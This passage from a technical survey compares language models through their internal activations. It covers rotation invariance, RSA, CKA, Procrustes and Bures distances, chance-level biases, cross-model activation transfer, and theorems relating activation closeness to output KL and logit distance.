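Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this while looking for ways to shrink language models. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Writing activations as rows, multiply the embedding matrix by $Q$, which rotates every token's starting vector. Each block reads the residual stream through an input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and writes to it through an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Replace these with $Q^\top W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}Q$. The new input matrix undoes the rotation,

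$$(hQ)(Q^\top W_{\text{in}})=hW_{\text{in}},$$

so the block does the same calculation as before, and the new output matrix rotates the result to match the rest of the stream. Multiplying the unembedding by $Q^\top$ undoes the rotation one last time, and the logits stay the same.

The proof requires that rotating a vector before normalisation gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides a vector by a multiple of its length, so it meets this requirement once its learned scales are merged into the next input matrix. LayerNorm does not meet it, because it treats one direction differently from the rest (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Ashkboos and colleagues therefore first move LayerNorm's subtraction of the average coordinate into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

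For a two-dimensional case, take model A's activations from the earlier example, (0, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 4), and leave out normalisation. Suppose the unembedding has the vector (0, 2) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "Lyon". On the prompt about France the activation is (0, 1), so the logits are 2 and 1. Now rotate everything by 90 degrees, which turns $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$. The activation becomes (−1, 0), the unembedding vectors become (−2, 0) and (−1, 1), and the logits are still 2 and 1. The same is true of every other prompt, yet all four measures report a large difference:

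| Measure | A compared with its rotated copy |
|---|---|
| Average paired cosine | 0 |
| Gaussian KL | 6 nats |
| W2 | 4.24 |
| Squared MMD, RBF kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.58 |

The Wasserstein distance is as large as the greatest distance between any two of A's activations. Nothing makes independent training runs arrive at the same rotation, so raw distances between their activations are almost useless for comparing behaviour.

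When two models' internal coordinates differ, researchers can compare how each model arranges the same inputs relative to each other, or they can fit a map from one model's coordinates to the other's and measure the remaining mismatch.

### Comparing relations among inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each model, then correlates the two models' lists of distances. Because it compares only these distances, rotating a model's activations does not change the result, and the models can have different widths. Wu and Khosla used RSA to compare 16 models.

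Suppose model C has only one coordinate, with values 0, 1 and 2 on the three prompts. The distances between prompts are 3, 4.24 and 3 in model A and 1, 2 and 1 in model C, so their correlation is 1. Swapping C's activations on the last two prompts lowers the correlation to −0.5. RSA is a paired comparison, so it can detect swapped responses that unpaired measures miss.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two activation samples, with one row per text, after subtracting each model's mean activation. Linear CKA is

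$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which hold the dot products between every pair of texts. It is 0.95 for A and C, and 0.47 after the swap. CKA is also related to MMD. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which introduced CKA for this purpose, the numerator is, up to a constant, a squared MMD between the models' joint activations on matching texts and the joint activations they would have if the texts were matched at random.

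Neighbour overlap keeps even less information. For each text, researchers find the $k$ other texts with the closest activations in each model. The score is the share of these neighbours that the models have in common, averaged over all texts. With $n$ texts, unrelated models score $k/(n-1)$ on average, or about 0.5% with 10 neighbours and 2,048 texts.

Two models can agree on each text's nearest neighbours but disagree on the distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a nonlinear change that keeps all the distances in the same order leaves every text's neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA. Neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the probe set. With more texts, each text's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the score measures agreement on finer distinctions and tends to fall.

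### Fitting a map first

The Procrustes method looks for the rotation that brings one sample closest to the other, text by text:

$$P(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F.$$

A standard matrix decomposition gives the best $Q$ directly. If one model is narrower, padding its activations with zeros makes the widths equal. The distance between model A and a rotated copy of itself is zero, as it should be.

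Linear regression allows any matrix instead of a rotation, and the usual score is $R^2$, the share of variance in one model's activations that the other's predict. The score depends on which model is used to predict the other. Model A's activations predict model C's perfectly, but C's predict only 75% of the variance in A's, because C has lost a dimension.

A more flexible map can hide real differences between models. Suppose a signal has a standard deviation of 10 in one model and 0.01 in the other. A regression can multiply the weaker signal by 1,000 and produce a perfect match, even if that signal has no effect on the second model's later layers. A rotation cannot rescale the signal, so the difference remains visible.

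Flexible maps also fit noise. With 300 texts and 4,096 coordinates, a regression can usually reproduce any target exactly, including random numbers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves more generally that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear map gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. Adding texts reduces this overfitting only gradually. With 10,000 texts, a regression between two unrelated models would still explain about 41% of the variance in the texts used to fit it. Researchers therefore need to fit the map on some texts and score it on others, even when the map is a rotation, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters.

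### A Wasserstein distance that ignores rotation

Comparing relations and fitting a rotation can amount to the same thing. In *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) write $K_X=XX^\top$ and $K_Y=YY^\top$ for the tables of dot products between texts and prove that

$$P(X,Y)^2=\text{tr}\,K_X+\text{tr}\,K_Y-2\,\text{tr}\big(K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

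The right-hand side is the squared Bures distance, the part of the Fréchet distance that compares covariance matrices. The Procrustes distance is therefore the W2 distance between zero-mean normal distributions with covariances $K_X$ and $K_Y$. The proof shows that the last trace equals the maximum overlap between the samples over all rotations.

For models A and C, the formula gives a squared distance of 12 + 2 − 2 × 4.24, or 5.51, so the distance is 2.35. Fitting the rotation gives the same distance.

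This distance uses covariances between texts, unlike the Fréchet distance between the models' activations, which uses covariances between coordinates. The Fréchet distance therefore changes under rotation and does not depend on which text produced which vector. Swapping C's last two activations raises the Procrustes distance from 2.35 to 2.83 but leaves the Fréchet distance unchanged.

CKA compares the same two tables but treats them as ordinary vectors, and Harvey and colleagues show that this choice affects the similarity score. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, the Bures similarity of A and C is 0.87, and their CKA is 0.95. In general, the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three, so one cannot substitute for the other.

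### Why unrelated models can score high

Ordinary CKA is biased upwards when texts are few and coordinates many. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for random, unrelated data. If both samples have $d$ coordinates and $n$ texts, it reduces to

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{d+n+1}.$$

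With 4,096 coordinates, the baseline CKA score is 0.93 for 300 texts and 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations vary in fewer effective directions, so their baseline is lower. The bias comes from the dot product of each text's activations with themselves, and debiased CKA removes it. In Murphy and colleagues' tests on brain recordings, shuffling the images hardly changed the ordinary score, while the debiased score fell to zero.

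The inputs can also make unrelated networks look alike. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random image networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 images, the CKA between their first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned copy. Similar images tend to stay similar after a random layer, so both random networks represented the same images as similar. When Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of each network's similarity table that input similarity predicted, the scores fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. Untrained language models presumably look alike for a similar reason, because they represent texts that share words as similar.

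An untrained control is therefore essential, but it can be hard to interpret. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, then repeated the comparison with random weights:

| Similarity score | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
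| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |

Training seems to have removed nearly all the similarity between the models, as measured by CKA and Procrustes. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this apparent loss to a few very large coordinates, which dominate both scores more in trained models than in untrained ones.

Chance baselines support that explanation and may account for the whole reversal. The word list contained 24 pairs, so at most 48 words. If the study used ordinary CKA, random vectors as wide as these models' activations (896 and 768 coordinates) would score about 0.94 on 48 words. If a single huge coordinate dominated each trained model, the effective width would be 1 and unrelated models would score about 0.02. The observed values are not far from these two baselines. With one dominant coordinate, the Procrustes score should also be the square root of CKA,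 and √0.014 is indeed 0.12. So neither CKA value is good evidence about what the models have in common. Neighbour overlap, which large coordinates distort less, was three to six times higher after training, but this result comes from only one pair of models and a short list of words.

Searching for the best-matching layers adds another bias, because the highest of many scores is high even by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for this by shuffling one model's inputs, repeating the whole search and measuring how far the real maximum exceeds the shuffled ones. They used this method to test the hypothesis that more capable models converge on a common representation of the world. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86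 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

Shi and colleagues dispute the second part. When a score is the maximum over layers, its chance level depends on how many effective dimensions the activations have, so correcting for chance can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, the corrected trend kept its original sign. Convergence in overall geometry therefore remains an open question. Choosing layers before looking at the scores seems better than searching for the highest score and correcting it afterwards.

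### Shared neighbours at similar depths

The clearest evidence that language models share structure comes from comparing which texts have similar activations in each model. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 24 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on 2,048 web texts and compared the last-token activations at every pair of layers. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of the 10 nearest neighbours (the texts with the most similar activations), compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared 6 of 10, but Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none.

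In every pair of models, layers at the same relative depth had significantly more neighbours in common, in the statistical sense, than other layers did. Language models thus seem to pass through a similar sequence of arrangements, spread over however many layers they have.

Two models can have the same neighbours for a text without understanding it in the same way, since the neighbours may share only a superficial feature. For example, many of the texts near the ice-climbing article at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The result also depends on the probe set. On web text, Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar neighbours at all depths. On prompts that tested instruction-following, their neighbours in the late layers were much less similar, and this is the difference that matters most to users.

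### Using one model's state in another

Two models with similar geometry arrange inputs in similar ways, but their states may not be interchangeable. A small mismatch in a direction that one model's later layers rely on could be enough to stop those layers from using the other model's activations.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested interchangeability directly. A recipient model reads "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". The researchers take a donor model's activation at the word "France", convert it to the recipient's coordinates and put it in place of the recipient's activation at "Germany". The swap succeeds if the recipient now answers "Paris". The conversion is

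$$\hat z_B=\mu_B+sR(z_A-\mu_A),$$

where $z_A$ is the donor's activation, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the models' mean activations, $R$ is a Procrustes rotation and $s$ is a single number that matches the overall spread.

They fitted the rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on facts about other subjects, using 20 pairs drawn from 12 models. The median success rate was 41%, with a range of 34% to 46%. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. Using the recipient's own activation at "France" as the replacement gave a median success rate of only 55%, presumably because other parts of the computation still contained information about Germany. The rotated activation therefore worked about three quarters as often as the recipient's own.

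More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, was significantly better for one pair of models and worse for eleven. Its disadvantage probably came largely from predicting vectors that were too short, because rescaling its output made it better for four pairs and worse for three. A small neural network was also better for one pair and worse for eleven. Chaining two rotations to go from one model to another through a third kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy.

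This is strong evidence that independently trained models store some facts in a similar form. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models already recalled and chose the layers where swaps worked best. Models can also give different answers even when their states are transferable. A donor's rotated state let the recipient answer 18% of the facts that the recipient stored but could not recall by itself.

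Transferring activations between models has been less reliable when the receiving model generates text freely. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert activations between three pairs of models. For unseen questions, the converted activation was closest to the correct one out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases, against 5% by chance. But when he inserted converted activations while the receiving model generated text, the text matched the source question in 23% of trials for one pair, against 0% in a control. For the other two pairs, which both had Mistral-7B as the receiver, the rate was 0%. Even the successful matches were loose. In one, a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle. The failures may reflect the set-up more than the models, since he ran only 30 trials per pair and used a placeholder prompt instead of a natural sentence.

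A successful transfer can also overstate how similar two models are. In model stitching, researchers train a map from one network's activations to another's so that the second network's later layers produce the right outputs. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, warns that such a map can exploit information the source network never used, and that earlier work had successfully stitched networks trained on notably different tasks. Grant's alternative learns a rotation for each network, exchanges only the part of the activation that affects the behaviour in question, and requires the exchange to work both ways. If a map works only from the model whose activations carry more information to the other, the pair could pass the stitching test but fail this one.

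## What can be proved about close activations and close outputs

If two models share an unembedding, close activations at the last layer guarantee close outputs. Identical outputs guarantee only that a linear map can convert one model's last-layer activations into the other's, and nearly identical outputs do not guarantee this.

### From last-layer activations to outputs

Let $a$ and $b$ be two models' last-layer activations on the same input, after the final normalisation. If the models share an unembedding with a vector $w_v$ for each token $v$, their logits for that token differ by $\delta_v=w_v\cdot(a-b)$. Putting the softmax into the formula for KL divergence gives

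$$\text{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_B)=\mathbb E_A[\delta]+\ln\mathbb E_A[e^{-\delta}],$$

where $\mathbb E_A$ is an average over tokens weighted by A's probabilities. Let $R$ be the range of the logit differences, the largest $\delta_v$ minus the smallest. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about quantities confined to an interval, says that the last term is at most $-\mathbb E_A[\delta]+R^2/8$. Therefore

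$$\text{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_B)\le\frac{R^2}{8}.$$

When the logit differences are small, the KL divergence is about half their variance. The variance of a quantity confined to an interval of width $R$ is at most $R^2/4$, and half of that gives the factor of $1/8$.

In the first softmax example, the logits for "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" were 5, 3 and 2. If model B's logits are 4.8, 3.1 and 2, the differences are 0.2, −0.1 and 0, so $R$ is 0.3 and the bound is 0.011 nats. The actual divergence is 0.005 nats.

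To state the bound in terms of activations, let $D$ be the greatest distance between any two tokens' unembedding vectors. Then $R\le D\lVert a-b\rVert$, and averaging over the probe set gives

$$\text{Output KL}\le\frac{D^2}{8}\times\text{mean squared paired distance}.$$

This bound can be very loose because it assumes that the activations differ in the worst possible direction. If the learned scales are merged into the unembedding, RMSNorm gives an activation with 4,096 coordinates a length of 64. Two such activations with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are 9 units apart. If $D$ is 1.5, the logit differences could have a range of 13.6, and the bound is 23 nats. A shift of the same length in a random direction would typically change the gap between two tokens' logits by only about 0.2.

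Multiplying $a-b$ by the unembedding gives the exact range. But computing the outputs takes hardly any more work, so the bound is more useful for explanation than for saving computation.

### Where the bound fails

Close activations at an earlier layer don't guarantee close outputs, because later layers can amplify a small difference. If each of 16 remaining layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, a gap of 0.01 can grow to about 6.6. Attention also brings in information from other positions, so close activations at one position are not enough. Two fine-tuned models with identical activations at layer 16 can still differ in the weights of layer 17, and therefore in their outputs. Hinostroza and colleagues' proof about removing layers rules out any general bound on output differences based on cosine similarity at a middle layer.

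**Different unembeddings.** If the models' unembedding vectors are $w_v$ and $u_v$, the logit difference is

$$w_v\cdot a-u_v\cdot b=w_v\cdot(a-b)+(w_v-u_v)\cdot b.$$

The last term remains even when $a=b$. If B has the same activations as A but swaps the unembedding vectors of "Paris" and "Lyon", it answers "Lyon" whenever A correctly answers "Paris".

**Unpaired distances.** B can be wrong on every prompt even when the Wasserstein distance (W1) is zero, as in the first example of an unpaired comparison. But a small distance does limit how much the models' average token probabilities can differ. Moving the last activation by one unit changes any token's probability by at most $D/4$, so by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a token's average probability over the probe set can differ between the models by at most $D/4$ times W1. With $D=2$ and W1 = 0.1, that is 5 percentage points.

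### Similarity relative to a class of readouts

A more general approach is to measure what information a simple readout could extract from the activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) builds on the concept of usable information, the amount by which activations reduce the prediction loss of the best readout in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers.

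Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the task is to say whether they match. A linear classifier can do no better than guessing, so the linearly usable information is zero. A small neural network can solve the task perfectly, so the information usable by that network is 0.69 nats.

Almudévar and Ortega call two sets of activations functionally similar on a task if neither adds usable information to the other. They call them representationally similar if a map in the chosen class can reconstruct each from the other. They prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity on every task whose answer depends only on the input, provided that composing two maps in the class gives another map in the class. The proof maps one model's activations to the other's and then applies the other model's readout.

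The converse is false because models can discard different irrelevant details. If one model records a review's sentiment and language and another records its sentiment and length, they are functionally similar for sentiment, but neither model's activations can be reconstructed from the other's.

This definition of functional similarity is weaker than behavioural similarity because it concerns what the best readout could predict rather than what the model's own later layers do. The two models with swapped unembedding vectors for "Paris" and "Lyon" have identical activations, so they count as functionally similar even though they give different answers.

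To test the theory, Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. They measured representational similarity by the $R^2$ of a map from one layer's activations to the other's. For functional similarity, they used model stitching and divided the stitched model's accuracy by the receiving model's normal accuracy. For both measures, they took the lower of the scores from the two directions.

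As $R^2$ approached 1, the chance that the accuracy ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. This held for rotations, rotations with scaling, and general linear maps with an offset. High accuracy ratios were also common when $R^2$ was low, as the theory allows.

The result at an $R^2$ near 1 is reassuring but not surprising, since an $R^2$ of exactly 1 means perfect reconstruction. The experiment did not include language models, and the result may not carry over to them. In GPT-2, a map that reproduced only the directions that together account for 99.9% of the variance would have an $R^2$ of 0.999, but Salfati's experiment suggests that it would preserve the model's behaviour poorly.

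### Equal outputs imply a linear map

An exact theorem holds in the opposite direction for models that compute probabilities by multiplying the last activation by an unembedding and taking the softmax, as most language models do. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a version of it in 2021, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues restate and prove it in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025).

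The theorem requires a diversity condition: the differences between activations must span the whole activation space, and so must the differences between unembedding vectors. This needs more tokens than coordinates. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand coordinates, so the condition probably holds. If two models have the same number of coordinates, one of them meets the condition, and they give every token the same probability on every input, then

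$$a(x)=M\,b(x)$$

for some invertible matrix $M$ that is the same for all inputs.

The proof is short. Equal probabilities mean equal log ratios between any token $v$ and a reference token $0$, so

$$(w_v-w_0)\cdot a(x)=(u_v-u_0)\cdot b(x).$$

If the activations have $d$ coordinates, we can choose $d$ tokens whose differences $w_v-w_0$ are linearly independent. Stacking the equations for these tokens gives $Wa(x)=Ub(x)$, where $W$ is invertible, so $a(x)=W^{-1}U\,b(x)$. $W^{-1}U$ must also be invertible, because otherwise A's activations could not span the space.

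Raw distances between activations can still be large when the outputs are identical. Without normalisation, a model could multiply one activation coordinate by 100 and divide the matching unembedding coordinate by 100. Its outputs would stay the same, but the activation (1, 1) would become (100, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. With RMSNorm, once the learned scales are merged into the unembedding, all activations in both models have the same length. If the inputs are varied enough, $M$ must then preserve length, so it can only be a rotation or reflection.

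### Small output KL does not imply similar activations

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the theorem does not extend to models whose outputs are only approximately equal, when KL divergence is the measure of closeness. They construct pairs of models whose output KL is arbitrarily small but whose activations are far from linearly related. This makes the theorem less useful, because no two separately trained models have exactly equal outputs.

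A version with four tokens and two coordinates shows how this works. On each input, one token is clearly the best answer:

| Best answer | Model A's activation | Model B's activation |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In both models, each token's unembedding vector has length $\rho$ and points in the same direction as the activation for that answer. In model B, "dog" and "car" therefore swap positions, in both the activations and the unembedding vectors.

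No linear map can convert A's activations to B's. In A, the activations for "cat" and "car" are opposite, so a linear map would have to send them to opposite vectors, but in B they are at right angles.

When the best answer is "cat", A's logits for "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" are $\rho$, 0, $-\rho$ and 0, and B's are $\rho$, $-\rho$, 0 and 0. Both models prefer "cat" and disagree only about which wrong answers are least likely. As $\rho$ grows, both become more certain of "cat" and the disagreement has less effect on the KL divergence. The divergence is the same for all four inputs:

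| $\rho$ | Output KL | Variance in B's activations that a linear map from A's explains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.129 nats | 50% |
| 6 | 0.015 nats | 50% |
| 12 | 0.00007 nats | 50% |

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more extreme case. Increasing the length of the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates two models' activations, never rose above 0.001.

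The remaining difference in behaviour is small, but raising the sampling temperature can increase it. A temperature of 4 divides the logits by 4, so the models with $\rho=12$ would behave like those with $\rho=3$, and their output KL would rise to 0.129 nats.

The construction relies on both models being almost certain of the answer. Language models are often uncertain about the next token, so output KL can detect more differences in probability. But even then, usually only a few of the many thousands of possible tokens are plausible, and output KL gives little weight to the rest.

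It is less clear how often ordinary training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with only two activation coordinates on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. The activations for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships in one model, and between those for automobiles and horses in another. The models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

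This resembles the swap in the construction, but the KL divergence between the two models' outputs was about 1.1 nats, which is not tiny when guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. The experiment shows that models with similar accuracy can arrange their activations differently, though the classes had unusually little room with only two coordinates.

Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on a simpler task with synthetic data, using hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and up to twenty random seeds per width. Wider networks had more similar activations and more similar outputs, as measured by a distance designed for comparing outputs. Training may therefore make similar activations more likely in large models, even though a small output KL does not guarantee them.

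### Distances that count unlikely tokens

Output KL misses the swapped activations because it gives very little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose A gives a token a probability of one in a thousand, B gives it one in a million, and both give the rest to a single other token. The first token's log probabilities differ by 6.9, but the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats. A distance must count such differences if a small value is to guarantee similar activations.

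**Log-likelihood variance distance.** This is the distance that Nielsen and colleagues used for the networks of different widths. For each token, it compares how the log probability varies over inputs in the two models, after rescaling. The main term is the largest value over tokens of

$$\text{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\ln p_A(v\mid x)}{s_A(v)}-\frac{\ln p_B(v\mid x)}{s_B(v)}\right],$$

where $\text{sd}_x$ is the standard deviation over inputs and $s(v)$ is the standard deviation of the log ratio between token $v$ and a reference token. Another term exchanges the roles of inputs and tokens, and two more, with a small weight, compare the scales themselves. Dividing by $s(v)$ prevents longer unembedding vectors from hiding the disagreement. In the simulation in which output KL fell to 0.0001, this distance stayed at about 1.32.

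Nielsen and colleagues prove that if the distance is at most $\epsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the models' activations and unembeddings is at most $2d\epsilon$, for $d$ coordinates. The dissimilarity is at most about 1, so the guarantee is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2d)$, which is 0.00012 for 4,096 coordinates. For the two CIFAR-10 models, the distance would have to be below 0.25, but it was about 1.55.

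**Logit distance.** A later paper offers a simpler measure. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, subtract the average logit from each model's logits and define

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb E_x\sum_v\big(z_A(v\mid x)-z_B(v\mid x)\big)^2,$$

where $z$ denotes the centred logits. In the four-token example, the logit distance rises from 4.2 to 17.0 as $\rho$ rises from 3 to 12, while output KL falls almost to zero.

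They prove that

$$\text{mean canonical correlation}\ge1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{d\,\mu_d},$$

where $\mu_d$ is the variance of A's logits along the least variable of the $d$ directions that its activations can produce. A small logit distance therefore guarantees a nearly linear relationship, unless some activation direction hardly affects the logits. GPT-2 has about a dozen such directions, so the bound could be uninformative for it even if the logits were very close.

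Output KL is also at most half the squared logit distance. This bound is much looser than $R^2/8$ when the vocabulary is large. If half of 100,000 logits rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, the bound is 500 nats, while $R^2/8$ is 0.005 nats.

A bound in the other direction needs every token to have a probability of at least some $\tau<1/3$ in both models:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\text{Output KL}.$$

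With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 0.00001. An output KL of 0.001 nats then guarantees only that the logit distance is below 230. In practice the least likely token probably has a probability much lower than 0.00001, which makes the guarantee even weaker.

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether the choice of distance matters for distillation by training student classifiers to match a teacher's outputs with either KL divergence or the squared logit distance. One of the datasets, SUB, contains artificial images of birds, each labelled with a class and an attribute such as crest colour. The researchers trained the teacher so that a linear classifier could read the class and the attribute from its activations, then tested whether the same was true of the students.

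| Dataset | Student matches | Class accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 99.9% | 0.58 | – |
| Synthetic | Logits | 99.9% | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 49.3% | 0.76 | – |
| SUB | KL | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| SUB | Logits | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |

On SUB, both students identified the birds about as well as the teacher, which scored 91%. The attribute could be read from the teacher's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 3% for random guessing, but it was almost unreadable from the KL student's activations. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two models' activations contain the same linearly readable information.

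The experiment is weaker evidence about small KL divergences. On the synthetic data and SUB, the students trained on logits were closer to the teacher even in KL divergence. Training on KL may have worked less well, so part of the difference in activations could come from a difference in outputs.

Nielsen and colleagues point out that matching logits also makes the student copy the teacher's preferences among unlikely answers, which may be noise. They did not test language models, where this could matter more because nearly all tokens are unlikely at any given position.

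### Middle layers

The theorems about equal outputs and logit distance cover only the last layer. At earlier layers, equal outputs do not guarantee any simple relationship between two models' activations without further assumptions. Braun and colleagues, for example, arranged a network's activations in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs on the training data.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a result for middle layers by restricting what the later layers can do. Suppose the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, and training always leads to the same outputs. Then a rotation, reflection and shift can bring the middle-layer activations from any two training runs to within

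$$c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

of each other, where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, $L$ is zero and so is the error.

The error grows quickly with even slight distortion. The square root is 0.14 when $L$ is 0.01 and 1.73 when distances can double or halve. The condition fails if the later layers ignore even one direction, because they shrink distances along it to zero. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, although some common training techniques encourage it. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, so it offers little assurance about two particular language models.

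### New prompts and longer answers

Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree on a probe set because its inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal larger differences.

If 300 prompts drawn at random from a source all have a divergence below a chosen threshold, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of prompts from that source do too. This guarantee does not extend to prompts from other sources.

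Small differences between next-token probabilities can also add up over a long answer. For answers of $T$ tokens, the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole answers is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{y_{<t}\sim A}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_A(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p_B(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\big],$$

where A writes the preceding text $y_{<t}$. Pinsker's inequality says that the chance of any particular kind of answer, such as a refusal, can differ between the models by at most the square root of half the total divergence.

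| KL per token | Largest difference for one token | Largest difference for a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 5 percentage points | 87 percentage points |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.7 percentage points | 12 percentage points |

These are worst cases, and most pairs of models would probably differ by much less. But the calculation requires the KL per token on text that A generates. A small output KL on web pages is not enough, because A's answers could lead to contexts that those pages do not contain.

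## Do activation measures agree with outputs?

The proofs do not show how often models trained in practice have close outputs when their activations are close. The most direct test would be to compute cosine similarity, Gaussian KL, Wasserstein distance and MMD for many pairs of language models, then compare each measure with the differences between the models' outputs. No published study seems to have done this. The evidence comes from benchmarks of other activation measures, studies that compare one measure with outputs, and comparisons of several distances within a single model.

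### How to test an activation measure

Researchers compute an activation distance and an output distance for every pair in a set of models, then check whether the two distances rank the pairs in the same order. Four models form six pairs:

| Pair | Activation distance | Rank | Output KL | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 2 | 0.05 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 3 | 0.04 | 2 |
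| B and D | 0.8 | 4 | 0.22 | 4 |
| A and D | 0.9 | 5 | 0.30 | 6 |
| C and D | 1.1 | 6 | 0.25 | 5 |

The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 0.89. Comparing ranks avoids assuming that output KL grows in proportion to the activation distance.

A high correlation can be weak evidence of agreement when it depends on one outlying model. Model D is far from the other three by both distances, and the correlation across the three pairs that exclude it is 0.5.

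The same thing can happen with more models. Ten models form 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them. Suppose one unusual model's nine pairs have the largest distances on both measures, while the two rankings of the other 36 pairs are unrelated. The correlation is then about 0.48. If the 45 pairs were independent, a correlation that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but here a single model produces it.

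A better test is to shuffle the models' names in one of the two distance tables many times and recompute the correlation after each shuffle. Each shuffle moves all nine of a model's distances together. The unusual model keeps its place in one shuffle in 10, and the correlation is 0.48 or higher in roughly one shuffle in 20.

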